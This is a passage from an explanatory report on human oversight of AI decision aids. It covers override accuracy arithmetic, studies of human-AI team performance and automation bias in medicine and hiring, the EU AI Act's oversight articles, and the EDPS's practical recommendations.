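B's catch rate, the share of the aid's errors that the operator stops, is 60%. B's wrong-rejection rate, the share of the aid's correct answers that the operator overturns, is 6%. An employer needs both rates, because an operator who rejects everything catches 100% of the errors but also overturns every correct answer.

Write r for the aid's reliability, k for the catch rate and w for the wrong-rejection rate. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one always produces the right one, so the share of cases that end up right is

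r(1 − w) + (1 − r)k

This is higher than r, the aid's result on its own, when

k / w > r / (1 − r)

For a 95% reliable tool, the right-hand side is 19. B's catch rate is only ten times the wrong-rejection rate, so B lowers the total. The condition gets harder to meet as aids improve. An operator who catches 60% of errors can reject up to 15% of the correct answers from an 80% reliable aid without lowering the total, but only about 3% from a 95% reliable one and 0.6% from a 99% reliable one.

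*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a more general version. It assumes that the aid is more accurate than the person and that any answer they agree on becomes the final answer. Under those assumptions, the pair does better than either alone if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. B's overrides did not meet this condition, since only 30 of the 87 were right.

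To apply this, a hospital needs results on comparable cases for the clinician alone, the tool alone, and both together. In a trial that only compares clinicians with and without the tool, B would look like a success and the 27 extra errors would go unnoticed. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* notes that the joint result typically falls between the other two, as B's does.

Whether that counts as success depends on the standard. Schlicker and colleagues propose two in their physician trial. One requires the pair to outperform the AI, and the other requires it to do no worse than the unaided person. B meets only the second. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and outperforming both the person and the system.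 An employer should choose the standard before seeing the results, because the same clinician can pass one and fail another.

A test should also record whether the operator caught each error early enough to prevent harm. If a clinician spots a false alarm only after surgeons have opened the patient's skull, the harm has already happened. Very short response times are a warning sign, because two seconds is not enough time to read a brain scan, but longer ones don't prove that the operator was paying attention.

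A test should also measure how well operators do their other work. The drone pilots whose aid missed failures watched their gauges more closely and spent less time searching for targets. A clinician could likewise catch most of an aid's errors by checking each case so slowly that other patients wait much longer.

### How often people lower the accuracy of a good aid

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported results for people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

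The average combines two opposite effects. Pairs performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, but 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone when the person was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues compare experiments by one research team that used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have been more accurate if they had always followed it. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either managed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

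There are two reasons to treat the averages with caution. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, points out that the meta-analysis found no overall loss or gain when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. The benefit over people working alone may also be smaller than 0.64, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish favourable results for that comparison.

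The split reappears in seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision.

| Share of diagnoses correct | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% |
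| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |

The pair did better than both only in the last three, where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI to begin with. (The AI was simulated in five of the seven, including all four failures.)

The radiologists who read the knee scans are a real example of clinician B's pattern. They corrected 203 of the AI's 306 errors, a catch rate of 66%, but their final answer was wrong in 249 of the 1,242 cases where the AI was right.

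Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that these clinicians deferred too little to the AI, perhaps because they had already committed themselves to an answer. The radiologists abandoned a right answer only 9% of the time when the AI was wrong, but kept a wrong answer 84% of the time when the AI was right. The other three failures show the same pattern less strongly. Campagner and colleagues instead call the problem a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

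In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes similar losses in baggage screening, face matching and sports betting. It cites the meta-analysis and a 2025 paper by Rieger and colleagues, *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*, for the general finding that people using an AI that outperforms them often do worse than the AI would alone. The problem also predates current AI. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that people using alarm systems were often worse than the alarm itself at telling problems from non-problems.

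In-Mind offers three explanations. People responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, they underestimate how good the AI is, and they trust human advice more. The third is the weakest, because the article supports it with the chest X-ray experiment, in which labelling advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy.

Better aids may even make the problem worse. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, found that participants used a diagnostic aid less efficiently as it became more useful.

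This is consistent with the evidence on over-reliance, since the same person can accept a third of an aid's errors and also reject some of its correct answers.

### When a person is still worth keeping

Total accuracy counts every mistake equally. Clinician B caught 30 errors and introduced 57, so B's overrides reduce harm if the average error caught would have done more than 1.9 times as much harm as the average error introduced. They clearly reduce harm if the 30 were bleeding patients whom the tool had cleared and the 57 were healthy patients sent for a second scan, but the hospital would be better off without them if the 57 were bleeding patients whom B sent home.

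Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where a rare error can have extremely serious consequences. They argue that even if an AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, it may be worth including people who reduce the number of such errors.

That argument depends on people catching the rare errors, and it takes many test cases to show that they do. An operator who stops all of 20 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14% (at 95% confidence). To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the operator would have to stop about 300 in a row. The planted errors would also have to resemble disasters that nobody has seen yet.

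An employer can also limit what an override does. For example, a hospital could let a clinician add a suspected haemorrhage to the tool's list at any time, but require a second opinion before anyone removes one. This would preserve the most important corrections, in which a clinician spots a haemorrhage the tool missed, and prevent some of the worst mistakes, in which a clinician dismisses a real one, though it would mean more false alarms.

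Some reasons for keeping a person involved have little to do with the number of errors. A clinician may know that the patient has refused surgery, and someone has to hear appeals from people the system turned down for a loan. In-Mind also argues that removing people from such decisions is often ethically unacceptable.

### When accuracy is the wrong measure

Oversight may also be meant to prevent discrimination, which needs a different test. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals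 earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

One group of 460 had no AI. Another 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but followed neither very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Still, the AI's weak influence was enough to change the outcome. The professionals favoured women without AI, neither gender with the fair AI, and men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants.

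An employer who measured only accuracy could reach the wrong conclusion. The generic AI predicted applicants' performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% compared with 85%). If the employer counted an override as a mistake whenever the AI's choice would have performed better, overseers who resisted the discriminatory AI would tend to score worse than those who obeyed it.

A suitable measure would compare how often equally qualified men and women succeed, with and without the AI. This requires many decisions, since choosing one man over one woman does not prove bias, and a judgement about what is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, imagine a provider that promises its system will select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If an employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75% and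 the system fails the provider's test. Yet interviewing one more woman would make the rates equal, and a court applying discrimination law might not use the provider's threshold.

In follow-up interviews, the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A company that wants its staff to prevent discrimination has to tell them so and reward them for doing it.

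### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

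The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

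Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026 in areas such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. The original dates may no longer apply, so anyone who has to comply should check the current consolidated text.

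### Is awareness enough?

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act gives the explicit duty concerning automation bias to providers, who control only some of its causes. Providers can change the interface and the instructions, but tiredness, workload, time pressure and training also contribute, and those depend largely on the deployer. The Act doesn't explicitly require deployers to do anything about automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read such a duty into Article 26.

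Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will think adding a notice is enough to ensure awareness. The experiments support this concern. The professionals who read that their AI might lead them to discriminate followed it anyway, and warnings that an AI can be wrong have reduced errors in some experiments but not in others. Conversely, a lighter workload could reduce over-reliance without making anyone more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore interpret Article 14 as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely.

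Naming only one bias could lead a provider that fears liability for over-reliance to design a system that encourages people to doubt it, and they might then reject more correct answers. This is a serious objection because people working with a superior AI already tend to lose accuracy by rejecting its correct answers. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases.

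Enforcement would be difficult in any case. A court can't infer automation bias from one wrong decision, because careful people also make mistakes. Repeating the work as an experiment would usually be too expensive, so courts would probably rely on experts to examine the conditions of oversight, such as what the overseers had been told and how quickly they decided.

The Act also lets providers assess for themselves that certain systems aren't high-risk, for example because the systems are not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper review. Article 14's oversight requirements then don't apply, even if people defer to such a system in practice and give it more influence than its provider assumed.

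Data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's final decision rests decisively on it, even when the person responsible has the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. An agreement rate may therefore matter legally, even though it is a poor measure of how well people catch errors.

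### The Supervisor's recommendations

The EDPS published its recommendations in September 2025 as practical advice, expressly not as an interpretation of the law. They cover much of what Laux and Ruschemeier find missing from Article 14. Under the recommendations, operators need enough time to review cases, decent working conditions, and the authority to override a system without fear of the consequences. Their training should include examples of the system's failures. When something goes wrong, the organisation should examine the interface, the number of alerts and the procedures before blaming the operator.

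Two cases that EDPS describes show why formal authority is not enough for effective oversight. Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients, while management set targets for the number of notices. In both cases, the obstacles came from how the work was managed, so a better interface would have done little to help staff.

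The EDPS also recommends that systems explain their decisions, though it acknowledges that explanations can increase over-reliance. For important decisions, it suggests a second reviewer, who can either check the first reviewer's decision or judge the case without seeing it. Judging the case without seeing the first decision looks safer, given how often Skitka's pairs of students missed the same events.

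External auditors should regularly examine how much operators rely on the system and whether operators should record their own judgement before seeing its output. Where there are too many decisions to review each one, the EDPS accepts sampling, with more checks on risky or low-confidence cases. It warns that sampling finds errors only after they have taken effect and does not help people whose cases are not selected.

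EDPS cites airport security as an example of work in which errors are rare. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals, then immediately tells screeners whether they found them. Screeners get practice, and their employer can measure what share of the fictional weapons they catch, though it also has to count how many harmless bags they stop.
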